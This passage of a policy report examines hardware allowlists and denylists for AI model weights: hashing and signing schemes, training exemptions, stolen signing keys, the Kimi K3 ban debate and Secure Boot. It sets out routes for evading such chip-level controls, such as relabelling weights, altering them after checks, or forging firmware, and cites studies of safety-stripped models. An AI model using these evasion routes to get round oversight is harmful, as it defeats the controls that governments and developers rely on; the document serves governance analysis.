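Sentry cuts each hash into 16-bit pieces, adds the corresponding pieces and discards any overflow. The order of the additions doesn't affect the total, but moving a block to a different position in the model does. A chip that receives weights in an unpredictable order could keep a running total and compare it with the signed value at the end, but it would still need each block's position in the model.

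Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. The 8.6-gigabyte model took up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU, depending on the hash function. The GPU was 11 to 269 times faster in Sentry's fastest design. The gain was smallest with SHA-256, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Signing the result took about 9 milliseconds, and the hashing needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory.

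In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025), two researchers at the chipmaker Intel, give a different estimate for ordinary processors. They calculate that checking 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each would take 50 to 100 hours. They also give speeds of 32 gigabytes a second for the connector between a computer and its GPU, and up to 3,000 gigabytes a second for the memory of the best GPUs. These figures give the following times for a 500-gigabyte model.

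| Step | Speed (gigabytes a second) | Time for 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing on a processor, slowest case in Gan and Ghodsi | 0.33 | 25 minutes |
| Hashing on a processor, Spoczynski and Melara's estimate | 1.4 to 2.8 | 3 to 6 minutes |
| Sending the weights to one GPU | 32 | 16 seconds |
| Hashing on a GPU, best case in Gan and Ghodsi | 89 | 6 seconds |
| Reading the weights once from GPU memory, theoretical limit | 3,000 | 0.2 seconds |

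The GPU figure assumes that the 269-fold gain applies to the 26-second case and that the speed stays the same for larger models. If both hold, a GPU can hash weights faster than they arrive, and a check during loading would add almost no time. A model of this size would need at least seven GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. They could split the hashing, but each would hold only part of the weights, so the signed list would need a separate hash for each part.

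Checking takes longer if the weights do not stay in the chip's memory. When Si and colleagues ran Kimi K3 on an Apple computer, it fetched about 24 gigabytes from storage for every token. Rechecking that data would take about a quarter of a second per token at Sentry's best speed, and 9 to 17 seconds at the speed that Spoczynski and Melara estimate for a processor.

Hashing parts of a model separately could also improve a denylist. Sentry can hash each layer, so a developer who retrains a few layers can show that the others have not changed. A denylist of layer hashes would catch a derivative that kept even one layer of a banned model intact. The list would stay small, because the hashes for all 581 layers of Sentry's 8.6-gigabyte test model would take up less than 20 kilobytes. But it would not catch a derivative in which every layer had changed, as happens when somebody compresses the whole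 model.

### Checking weights while the model runs

A check during loading doesn't stop someone from altering the weights between the check and their use. Spoczynski and Melara discuss this as an attack by outsiders on a company's model. With an allowlist, the owner could do the same and would have more reason to. The chip must therefore either prevent changes to approved weights or keep checking them.

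Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SILK*, describe a way to keep checking. Their design is for models compressed to a few bits per weight, and it hides the checks in the weights themselves:

1. Before anyone uses the model, a trusted program divides the weights into units of 256 bytes. With four bits per weight, each unit contains 512 weights.
2. For each unit, the program uses a secret key to calculate a 36-bit check that depends on the unit's contents, its position and the units before it. It stores the check by changing the last bit of some of the weights, choosing those where the change does least harm.
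3. When the chip reads the weights from memory, it recalculates the checks with the same key. It uses a unit only after the next unit has passed as well.
4. The chip releases no results until a longer check on the whole segment of 32 units has also passed.

In simulations of the circuit running a model with half a billion weights, the checks added 0.41 per cent to the time spent reading weights and computing with them. With memory four times as fast, the checks added 1.07 per cent. The extra data was 0.2 per cent of the size of the weights, and the models' errors in predicting text rose by less than 0.4 per cent on average. The circuit needed about 28 per cent more logic than a comparable conventional design. Including its memory, it took up a quarter as much space as the small AI processor it guarded, though the proportion would presumably be lower on a large chip.

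SILK's secret keys would make it awkward for a public allowlist. Unlike a digital signature, SILK's marks can be checked only with the secret key used to make them, so a chip that checks them must hold that key. If all chips shared a key, anyone who extracted it from one could approve models for all the others. Qi and colleagues assume a separate key for each device, but then each chip would need its own version of the model. A chip might avoid this by checking an ordinary signature when it loads the model, then adding its own marks with a key that never leaves the chip. Conventional marks, stored alongside the weights, would suit this better than SILK's, which take longer to prepare. In the same simulations, one design using conventional marks added 1.95 per cent to the running time.

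Most of these designs do not treat the user as an opponent. Gan and Ghodsi assume that users run the check faithfully, and Qi and colleagues exclude physical attacks. Naskar (2026), in *TESSERA*, plans for a hostile owner, in order to stop customers from copying a company's model. The weights stay encrypted in memory, and a circuit beside the AI processor decrypts them 64 bytes at a time with a key meant only for that device. Naskar expects this to reduce the memory's speed by 1.6 per cent, but nobody has yet built the chip. To show why the protection is needed, Naskar used only administrator rights to recover every byte of three unprotected models from the memory of an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots and other devices. A check that relied on the memory of such a machine would therefore also rely on its owner's honesty.

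### Signed programs as well as signed weights

Even a perfect check on weights would not be enough for a GPU that people can program freely. The chip can distinguish weights from other numbers, such as image or weather data, only by how the software labels them. If the chip required certificates only for numbers labelled as weights, an owner who controls the software could avoid the check by labelling weights as other data.

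Legitimate uses also complicate verification. Many developers adapt a model without changing its weights, using a small add-on called LoRA. Suppose one block of the model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. LoRA leaves this table unchanged and trains two narrow tables, of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product the software adds to the original. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as the block. The original would pass any integrity check even though the add-on changed how the model behaved. Spoczynski and Melara therefore want to verify the original and the add-on together.

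To close these gaps, the chip would also have to control the programs it runs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires AI chips to verify a signature on every operation inside a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of a laboratory's network that houses its most valuable models. Nothing runs there unless the laboratory has tested and signed it. The aim is to prevent theft of the weights, even by a state that spends up to a billion dollars on stealing them.

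According to the draft, approving each operation separately is not enough, because an intruder might combine approved operations into something harmful. The draft suggests that firmware could allow operations to run only in an approved sequence, or that the laboratory could merge many operations into one larger program and approve only that. An authority with a list of models would have the same problem, since approved multiplications can be combined to run an unapproved model. The authority would have to approve complete programs that accept weights only from memory the chip has already checked.

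A laboratory can work under such rules inside its enclave because it holds the signing keys, which lets it approve its own programs quickly, and because it runs many of its experiments elsewhere on its network. Owners of ordinary GPUs would find the rules much harder to work under, because AI software often generates new GPU programs while it is running. Sentry, a tool for checking signatures, also does this. A GPU that accepted only programs signed in advance would reject the ones Sentry generates, unless the authority had approved those programs or the software that produces them.

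Current chips also do not meet the draft's requirements. On Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to the H100, program verification depends on a trusted execution environment in the computer's main processor, and manufacturers do not promise that such environments will withstand physical attacks. The draft advises laboratories to approach chipmakers early because new security features take years to develop.

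Controlling which programs run could also restore some of the protection that an open-weight model loses on release. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests that every run of a model could be required to pass through access controls, safety filters and logging inside trusted hardware. The chip would have to block any program that ran a model without the filters, but it would not need to check whether the model itself was safe.

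### Training under an allowlist

Training changes a model's weights at every step. The program runs the model on some examples, measures the error and calculates a gradient *g* for each weight *w*, which measures how the error would change if the weight increased slightly. It then replaces *w* with *w* − *ηg*, where the small number *η* sets the step size. With a weight of 0.8137, a gradient of 0.2 and *η* = 0.001, the new weight is 0.8135, and even this tiny change gives the model a new hash.

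A strict allowlist would therefore stop training after one step. A hospital that fine-tuned an approved model in 1,000 steps would produce 1,000 sets of weights, and the chip would need a signature for each before it could go on to the next. The authority could not sign them in advance, because nobody knows what they will be. The hospital could not wait until the end to ask for approval either, because it has to run the model to train it and to test whether it works, so an allowlist on chips used for training needs an exemption.

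An unrestricted exemption for training would amount to switching the allowlist off, much like the developer modes on some phones. Every training step begins by running the model, so a chip that may train unsigned weights can also generate the model's answers. The owner can set the size of the steps to zero so that the weights don't change. In some kinds of training, the model produces thousands of complete answers for the program to score.

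An authority could limit the exemption to licensed developers. Ordinary users could still run signed models without a licence, but anyone who wanted to fine-tune one, including students and hobbyists, would have to apply for a licence. Every exempt chip could also run any model, and a thief or a dishonest employee would need access to only a few of these chips.

Alternatively, the chip could run only approved training programs that report the error and keep the answers hidden. That would make the exemption much less useful to someone who wanted to run a forbidden model. But developers need to read samples of a model's answers to catch mistakes that don't show up in the error figure, and the finished model would still need a signature before it could run anywhere else.

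The chip might provide that signature itself, certifying that an approved program had trained an approved model on approved data. Sentry can already authenticate both data and weights. The hospital would get its signature immediately after training, but somebody would have to examine its private records beforehand. The signature would show only how the hospital made the model. Approved data might still weaken the model's refusals, and the chip would sign the model without the authority having tested it.

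The Weight Enclave avoids the exemption because it checks programs and lets the weights change, which allows both training and fine-tuning. However, the drafters are not sure the method suits either use, and they list as an open question whether approved sequences or merged programs are feasible for training. The Weight Enclave cannot replace a model list because it does not restrict which weights a program uses.

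A denylist needs no training exemption, since it lets unfamiliar weights run.

### Stolen signing keys

Anyone who stole an authority's signing key could approve any model, and the chips could not detect the fraud. Spoczynski and Melara list stolen keys and compromised certificate authorities among the threats to model signing. With a denylist, a thief could unblock every banned model at once by issuing an empty register, or block a competitor's models by adding them to the register.

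An authority can keep its most important key offline in a vault and use it only to approve lesser keys, which do the daily signing. This becomes harder as the number of models to approve grows. Spoczynski and Melara point out that a model needs a new signature each time it is fine-tuned or compressed, often from a different organisation, and that a large company may have thousands of variants in use. Signing that many would require automated systems that are always online, and attackers could target each of them.

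Recovering from a stolen key would also be disruptive. If a thief steals a key in March and the authority finds out in June, the authority can tell the chips to reject the key, but this would also disable every legitimate model signed with it. The chips could keep accepting signatures from before March if the dates were reliable, but Spoczynski and Melara warn that attackers may falsify the dates too. Without reliable dates, the authority would have to sign all the legitimate models again and distribute the new signatures. An offline chip would continue to accept the thief's models until it received the order to reject the key.

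A public log like Sigstore's would help the authority discover a theft. If chips accepted an approval only with proof that it was in the log, the thief would have to publish each forgery, and the authority could notice approvals it never gave.

### Cryptography fixed in silicon

Signatures can also fail without a theft if somebody finds a flaw in the mathematics. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms that the American standards agency NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027. They had earlier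 expected the move to take several years.

They did not name the affected algorithms, so the public cannot tell whether the weaknesses apply to the signatures a model list would use. Most devices today rely on two older families, RSA and elliptic curves. Sentry signs models with an elliptic-curve algorithm, and Naskar's design puts a fixed RSA key in the chip.

Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to adopt the post-quantum standards sooner. *The NSA Urges Faster PQC Migration* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) lists firmware signing and hardware roots of trust among the top priorities. The agency also wants systems whose algorithms can be changed, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta,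 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

AI chips could be among that equipment. Suppose a chip's permanent start-up code verifies firmware with RSA, and somebody learns to forge RSA signatures. The forger could then sign firmware that leaves out the model check, and the chip would accept it. The manufacturer could send an update that verifies models with a post-quantum algorithm, but the forger could replace that update, because the start-up code would still verify firmware with RSA, possibly for as long as the chip lasts.

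Petrie and Aarne estimate that if a manufacturer began work in January 2027, chips with a new root of trust would displace older ones in frontier AI development between late 2030 and late 2034. Anthropic and OpenAI expect others to make similar discoveries, since laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. The two companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people attack widely used cryptography, but a developer cannot add such safeguards to weights it has already published. The models that an allowlist is meant to control may therefore help people break it.

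New chips could require two signatures on their firmware, one using an older type of algorithm and one using a post-quantum standard, so that a forger would have to break both. The extra signature would take up only a few kilobytes. The two-signature requirement would not help chips already in use.

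## Kimi K3 and the problem of banning a published model

In July 2026, American officials reportedly considered banning Chinese open-weight models. They were responding to Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. By the end of the month, anyone with enough storage could download it, so a ban would have had to deal with copies that nobody could recall. K3 is therefore a good test of what an allowlist or denylist in chips would catch.

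### The push for a ban

Moonshot unveiled K3 on July 17. Three days later, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), it stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing power to serve them. It still planned to publish the model's weights by July 27 so that other organisations could run K3 themselves. K3 came close to the best American models of the time. In Moonshot's own results, it scored 88.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work done by typing commands into a computer, compared with 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

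On July 20, the news site Axios reported that K3 had revived efforts within the Trump administration to impose a de facto ban on foreign open models. Zhang (2026) relayed the story for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*. Uko (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that the officials were concerned about cybersecurity, and warned that a ban on downloadable weights might be nearly impossible to enforce.

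In 2025 the Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). American companies would then have needed a licence to use those companies' models. In July 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the White House could also impose sanctions.

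Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A White House official added that Moonshot had used Nvidia chips it was not allowed to have, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). These charges concern how Moonshot made K3, and would be grounds for punishing the company even if the model were harmless. A chip that refused to run K3 because of them would be enforcing trade policy, so whoever runs a model list would need rules on which grounds justify blocking a model.

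### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

On July 24, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), posted on Microsoft's website. The signatories argue that open-weight models make AI cheaper, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. They concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they oppose prohibition, partly because people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'.

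*Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) notes that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies' shared worries about open weights. It also reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, thought extra scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. OpenAI then changed sides, at least in public. It and Google signed the letter that weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The letter had 77 signatories by July 27, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and eventually had about 270.

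Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which design most of the chips that would have to contain an American model list, had all just signed a request that the government not restrict open models.

On July 27, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected some critics' accusation that the company wanted a ban to protect its own business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement published by Anthropic, he says the company has never advocated a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, which he considers a danger whether or not the weights are public. He also worries that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but thinks banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not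 help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei would instead restrict chip sales to China, act against large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputes the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He wants tests before release to settle such questions, and accepts that testing would have to be global, including China.

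A model list would address Amodei's second concern more directly than a ban on business use, because it would apply to an attacker's chips as well as a company's. It would do little about his first concern, because a government that builds its own models could run them on chips without the list.

### What Moonshot published

Moonshot released K3's weights on July 27. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives their size as 1.56 terabytes, about three times that of the 500-gigabyte model in the earlier timing example. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 93 layers and uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. Moonshot stores most of the weights with four bits each, so K3 takes up much less space than its number of weights might suggest.

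Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone copy, change, publish and sell K3 and its derivatives. A company that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in 12 months. A product with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use. The licence has no clause allowing Moonshot to withdraw it, and withdrawing it would not delete the copies people already have.

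Half an hour before Kimi K3's release, nearly 3,700 developers were waiting to download its files from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to 李 (2026) in *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首*, a report for a Chinese business newspaper. Within 30 minutes of the release, K3 had more than 4,000 likes, which Hugging Face's chief executive called the fastest start in the site's history. Huawei and Alibaba both had K3 running on their own AI chips the same day. NVIDIA later offered it on a trial service, where the company describes the model as ready for commercial use.

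Nobody can reliably count the copies of K3. Hugging Face counts downloads from its own site, but the licence lets anyone redistribute the files, and a company can copy them to a thousand machines after one download.

Derivatives are almost as hard to count. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a version by hudabey, a user of the site, had all 96 weight files converted to another format by July 29 and shows 174 downloads in a month. Unsloth, a company that makes tools for running models, offers six versions in its guide *Kimi K3*, from a 594-gigabyte compressed copy to a 1.56-terabyte conversion with exactly the same weights as the original. Alibaba's Qwen family of models has more than 151,000 derivatives on the site, 4.7 times as many as Meta's Llama, according to reports that theCUBE Research cites. K3 will probably have far fewer, because Qwen includes many models small enough for a hobbyist to train at home.

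### Banning models that fail safety tests

In August, Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University argued for a different kind of ban, on open-weight models that fail government safety tests. The government's new safety reviews were voluntary and apparently left out open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea", but wants the government to test them like any others. He says the tests would have no force without a ban on models that fail.

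Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards after such tests, sometimes in minutes, which is a reason to test the model both with and without them. Many people think the ease of removal makes the tests pointless. MacCarthy replies that people can get around a closed model's safeguards too, and that this is no reason to leave them out. That only partly answers the objection, because the developer of a closed model can cut off a customer who misuses it, while the developer of an open one may never know about the misuse.

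The harder problem is recalling a model whose weights are already public. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says people share published weights worldwide within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that if governments outlaw guns, only outlaws will have them, and notes that gun bans have worked in many countries. He expects most people to get a banned model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on a large cloud service, and American law can reach both. The rest would have to go underground, as buyers of stolen credit cards do.

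This would probably keep ordinary businesses away from a banned model. It seems less likely to stop the few people who would use one in an attack, because a file is easier to copy than a gun. A firmware list would make the comparison with guns stronger by enforcing the ban through chips, which are hard to make and easy to count. MacCarthy admits that American law has little power over foreign data centres and suggests cooperating with China. A chip list has the same weakness, because an American rule for Nvidia's firmware would not apply to the Huawei and Alibaba chips that ran K3 on its first day.

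By early December, the administration had apparently not announced a ban. Moonshot had already published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5. A denylist that named only K3 would have needed a new entry after about three months.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals before Congress that would let the government block a dangerous model: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law. Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model is released, which would create a legal allowlist. Any of the three would still need some way to stop people running a model like K3, whose developer is abroad and whose weights are already public.

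### Three ways to write a denylist entry

If the authority decides to ban K3, it could identify the model in the register by the hashes of its files, the hashes of smaller blocks of weights, or a measure of similarity.

A list of whole-file hashes is the simplest kind of denylist entry. K3 has 96 weight files, so its entry would be 96 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about three kilobytes. The entry would catch every exact copy, whoever posted it. MIgion9's Hugging Face page, *Kimi K3*, repeats Moonshot's description of the model, and if its files are also the same, their hashes will match. But the entry would miss all of Unsloth's versions, including the conversion that has the same weights and gives the same answers.

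False alarms are almost impossible with this method if a chip refuses a model only when all 96 files match. The authority could instead have the chip refuse a model when any one file matches, but the chip would then also refuse a harmless derivative whose maker retrained a few layers and left the other files unchanged.

Hashing blocks of weights makes the register more sensitive but much larger. With blocks of 8,192 bytes, the size Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry uses, K3 has about 190 million blocks and its entry would take 6.1 gigabytes. The authority could save space by instead hashing each of K3's experts, the sub-networks that hold most of its weights. K3 has 896 experts in each of 92 layers, or 82,432 in total, and their hashes would fit in 2.6 megabytes.

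Like the layer hashes described earlier, block hashes would catch a model assembled partly from K3 but miss compressed copies. They might also miss Unsloth's exact conversion, depending on what the chip hashed, because a new file format can store the same numbers in a different arrangement.

They could also block harmless models. K3 includes a separate network of 401 million weights for processing images. If Moonshot used the same network in a harmless model, that model would contain listed blocks. Some blocks, such as one containing only zeros, are too ordinary to identify anything, and the authority would have to leave them out.

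A similarity test looks for weights that are close to K3's rather than identical. One common measure is cosine similarity. For two models with weights *a*₁, *a*₂, … and *b*₁, *b*₂, …, it is

*s* = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / √[(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …)(*b*₁² + *b*₂² + …)]

The result is 1 if the two sets of weights are the same or differ only in scale, and close to 0 for large, unrelated models. For example, rounding a model's three weights of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5 to the nearest half gives 1, −0.5 and 0.5, which have a similarity of 0.99 to the original weights. Another model with weights −0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 has a similarity of −0.19 to the original.

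The chip could make the comparison using a sample of K3's weights rather than a full copy. A million weights at four bits each take up half a megabyte, but the chip would have to identify which positions in the model the incoming weights came from. If it could, the test should catch compressed copies and most fine-tunes, since their weights usually stay close to the original. It would miss a model trained from scratch on K3's answers, because that model would not share K3's weights.

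A chip could compare a model's answers with K3's instead of comparing weights, but the authority would then have to decide how much agreement counts as a match. Unsloth's 861-gigabyte version picks the same next token as the original 90.4 per cent of the time, and its 594-gigabyte version 78.9 per cent. A threshold of 85 per cent would catch the larger version but miss the smaller, which Unsloth recommends as a good balance of size and quality. A lower threshold might catch unrelated models, since any two good models will agree on the many words that are easy to predict. If Kratsios is right that Moonshot distilled an American model to make K3, that model's answers may resemble K3's, and a ban on K3 could block the American model too.

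### Four users of K3

Four hypothetical people each have a version of K3. An engineer has Moonshot's original files, and a student has Unsloth's 594-gigabyte compressed copy. A law firm has fine-tuned K3 to summarise contracts. A criminal has a version that somebody trained to stop refusing dangerous requests. All four have new chips with up-to-date lists, and the authority has banned K3 or, under an allowlist, never signed it. The whole-file entry requires all 96 files to match.

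| Version of K3 | Allowlist | Denylist with whole-file hashes | Denylist with block hashes | Denylist with a similarity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's original | Does not run | Does not run | Does not run | Does not run |
| The student's compressed copy | Does not run | Runs | Runs | Does not run |
| The law firm's fine-tune | Does not run until signed | Runs | Runs only if every listed block has changed | Does not run |
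| The criminal's stripped version | Does not run | Runs | Runs only if every listed block has changed | Does not run |

A ban that uses whole-file hashes stops only the engineer, who has not tried to alter K3 and may have the best reasons for using it. Using the similarity test instead would stop everyone else too, including the law firm.

Every denylist method treats the law firm and the criminal the same way. Both have a version of K3 with slightly modified weights, and the purpose of the changes can't be inferred from their size. Someone has to examine the two models to tell them apart. The law firm would submit its model and wait for approval under an allowlist, whereas under a denylist with a similarity test it would appeal after its model was blocked. The authority would then need a small allowlist of exceptions to the denylist.

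The results change if the authority considers K3 safe and wants to ban only the stripped version. An allowlist would then include K3's original files, so the engineer could run them immediately. The student would have to wait until the authority had signed the compressed copy, and Unsloth alone would need six signatures for its six versions. A denylist would let the engineer, the student and the law firm carry on, and could stop the criminal with whole-file hashes of the stripped version. But the authority would have to find that version first, and the hashes would not block the next stripped version.

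Stripped models are common. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, identified 8,608 repositories of open-weight models with modified safety training (a repository is one model's page and files). He gave 20 representative modified models unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation and crime. They complied 80.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for unmodified models. Size made little difference, and some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as often as versions with 70 billion.

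More than half of the repositories used GGUF, the format of the K3 conversions by Unsloth and hudabey, so a register with hashes of the original files would have missed them. But a register could list all 8,608 repositories individually, and at one hash each they would take up only 275 kilobytes. The top 5 per cent of publishers also accounted for over 60 per cent of downloads. A small team watching the most popular publishers could therefore cover most of what people download, though not what a determined attacker makes in private.

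One safety assessment found that the original K3's safeguards "did not prevent" it from attempting to break into simulated computer systems, and that it helped develop attacks without objecting, according to Forkast. The findings were preliminary, and the simulated systems had no active defenders. If the findings hold up, the engineer's original copy could be about as useful for a cyberattack as the criminal's stripped one, and an authority that approved K3 because of its safeguards would have made a mistake.

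### Illustration: a register of a million hashes

A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so a register of one million hashes needs

1,000,000 × 32 bytes = 32 megabytes.

That is 0.04 per cent of the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, so storage is no obstacle to a denylist of whole files, even a very long one. Searching the list would also be quick. If the hashes are in order, the chip can compare a new hash with the middle entry, discard half the list and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons.

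A denylist that uses small blocks soon becomes too large. Each entry for a model as large as K3 would take 6.1 gigabytes, so 13 entries would fill the H100's memory and leave no room for a model. If each entry instead stored one hash per expert, entries for about 400 such models would fit in one gigabyte.

### Illustration: a false-match rate of 0.1 per cent

A similarity test will sometimes match a harmless model by mistake. Nobody has measured how often this would happen on a chip, so assume a rate of 0.1 per cent, or one harmless model in a thousand. Hugging Face's own report on January to August 2026 covers 2.96 million public model repositories, according to news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026). If nearly all of them are harmless, the test would wrongly block

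2,960,000 × 0.001 = 2,960 models.

Suppose the site also has 100 copies and derivatives of the banned model, and the test catches them all. It would then block 3,060 models, 97 per cent of them harmless. Because banned models are so rare, a test that is right 99.9 per cent of the time can still be wrong about most of the models it blocks.

A longer register blocks more harmless models. If each entry independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of matching a given harmless model, a register of 100 banned models would block 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 per cent, of the harmless ones, which is about 282,000 models.

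A chip could avoid many of these mistakes by checking size first, since a model with fewer than a billion weights cannot be a working copy of K3. Models that small account for 83 per cent of all downloads from Hugging Face, so most users would never encounter the similarity test. The size check would not help if the authority also banned small models. Contrary to the calculation's assumption, real mistakes would not be spread evenly. Most would probably fall on derivatives of the banned model, like the law firm's.

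### The approvals an allowlist would need

An allowlist starts by blocking all 2.96 million models. To restore everyone's previous access, the authority would have to approve nearly all of them, about a thousand times as many decisions as the 2,960 mistakes under the one-entry denylist.

It would also have to keep up with new models. Hugging Face had over 2.4 million models in January 2026, according to Contrary Research, so it gained up to 560,000 by the end of August, or roughly 2,500 a day. The rate was similar in 2025, when the number of repositories nearly doubled to more than two million (Hugging Face, 2026), or something like 2,700 more a day. Both figures exclude models that people uploaded and later deleted, and those that companies never publish.

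Reviewing 2,500 models a day at one hour each would take about 310 reviewers working eight hours a day, every day of the year. Proper safety tests can take weeks. Even at an hour each, one reviewer would need more than 50 years to review Qwen's 151,000 derivatives alone.

The authority could reduce the work considerably by ignoring repositories until someone asked about them, since many are duplicates, unfinished experiments or models that nobody else will ever run. It could also approve small models automatically, at the risk of missing a dangerous one. A student with ten experimental versions could not pay for quick approvals as easily as a large company could, and Sacks's warning about regulatory capture is strongest here. Training would still need its exemption.

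A denylist that uses only hashes requires almost none of these decisions, but it stops very few of K3's derivatives. Adding a similarity test makes the denylist more effective, but some of the work returns because people have to decide appeals. Even with 100 entries, the test would block about a tenth as many models as an allowlist blocks on its first day.

### The free-speech objection

Some people object to any licensing of weights because publishing a model may be a form of speech. U.S. courts are especially suspicious of laws that require government permission to publish.

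The closest precedent is from the 1990s, when American rules treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeal court held, by two judges to one, that the source code was protected speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the decision so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed the export rules before they decided it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeal court agreed that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

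First Amendment protection is less certain for model weights than for source code. Programmers write and read code to explain methods to each other, while nobody writes weights by hand or learns much by reading them. Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that weights mostly lack this protection. Arguments for protecting them are that researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them, and that a model's output is largely text. A government that can ban models could also ban one for the political views in its output and cite safety as the reason.

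A chip list would restrict running weights but not publishing them, which may make it easier to defend in court. A judge would still see the two designs differently, because a denylist requires the government to name a model and it could be made to justify the ban. Under an allowlist, everyone needs permission for every model, including a researcher who wants to run one only to criticise it, and the government can keep a model off all chips by not answering requests to approve it.

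### Chips already sold

Neither design works on a chip that has no check, and K3 already runs on many such chips. Unsloth's guide covers Nvidia's DGX Station, a Mac Studio connected to a second machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, and computers with no GPU. The smallest version needs about 610 gigabytes of memory to run well, but it can run more slowly with less by reading from the disk. Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips excludes Macs and ordinary processors. A firmware update could add a list to some existing chips, but anyone who wants to run K3 has a good reason not to install it, unless the chip also depends on an expiring licence. If the check comes only with new hardware, Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years suggests K3 will be long out of date before most frontier chips can block it. A list would work better against later models that are too large for old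 chips, and less well against small models, which keep improving and will run on almost any computer.

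## Secure Boot, which keeps both lists in one firmware

Most PCs already have both an allowlist and a denylist in their firmware for the software that starts the computer. UEFI Secure Boot enforces these lists. UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface) is an industry standard for PC firmware. The H100's Secure Boot accepts firmware only from Nvidia, but a PC has to start software from many publishers, much as an AI chip has to run models from many developers.

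Secure Boot is meant to stop bootkits, malicious programs that start before the operating system and can therefore hide from antivirus software. Windows has supported Secure Boot since Windows 8 came out in 2012.

### How a PC decides what may start

NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes four stores in the firmware:

- The approved database, or db, is the allowlist. It can contain hashes of single programs, but it mostly contains certificates. Each certificate holds a publisher's public key and approves every program that the publisher signs with the matching secret key.
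- The forbidden database, or dbx, is the denylist. It too can contain hashes and certificates.
- The key-exchange keys control changes to the two databases. Microsoft usually holds one of these keys and the PC's manufacturer another.
- The platform key controls changes to the key-exchange keys. Each PC has only one, usually the manufacturer's.

Before the firmware runs a start-up program, it consults the databases in a fixed order:

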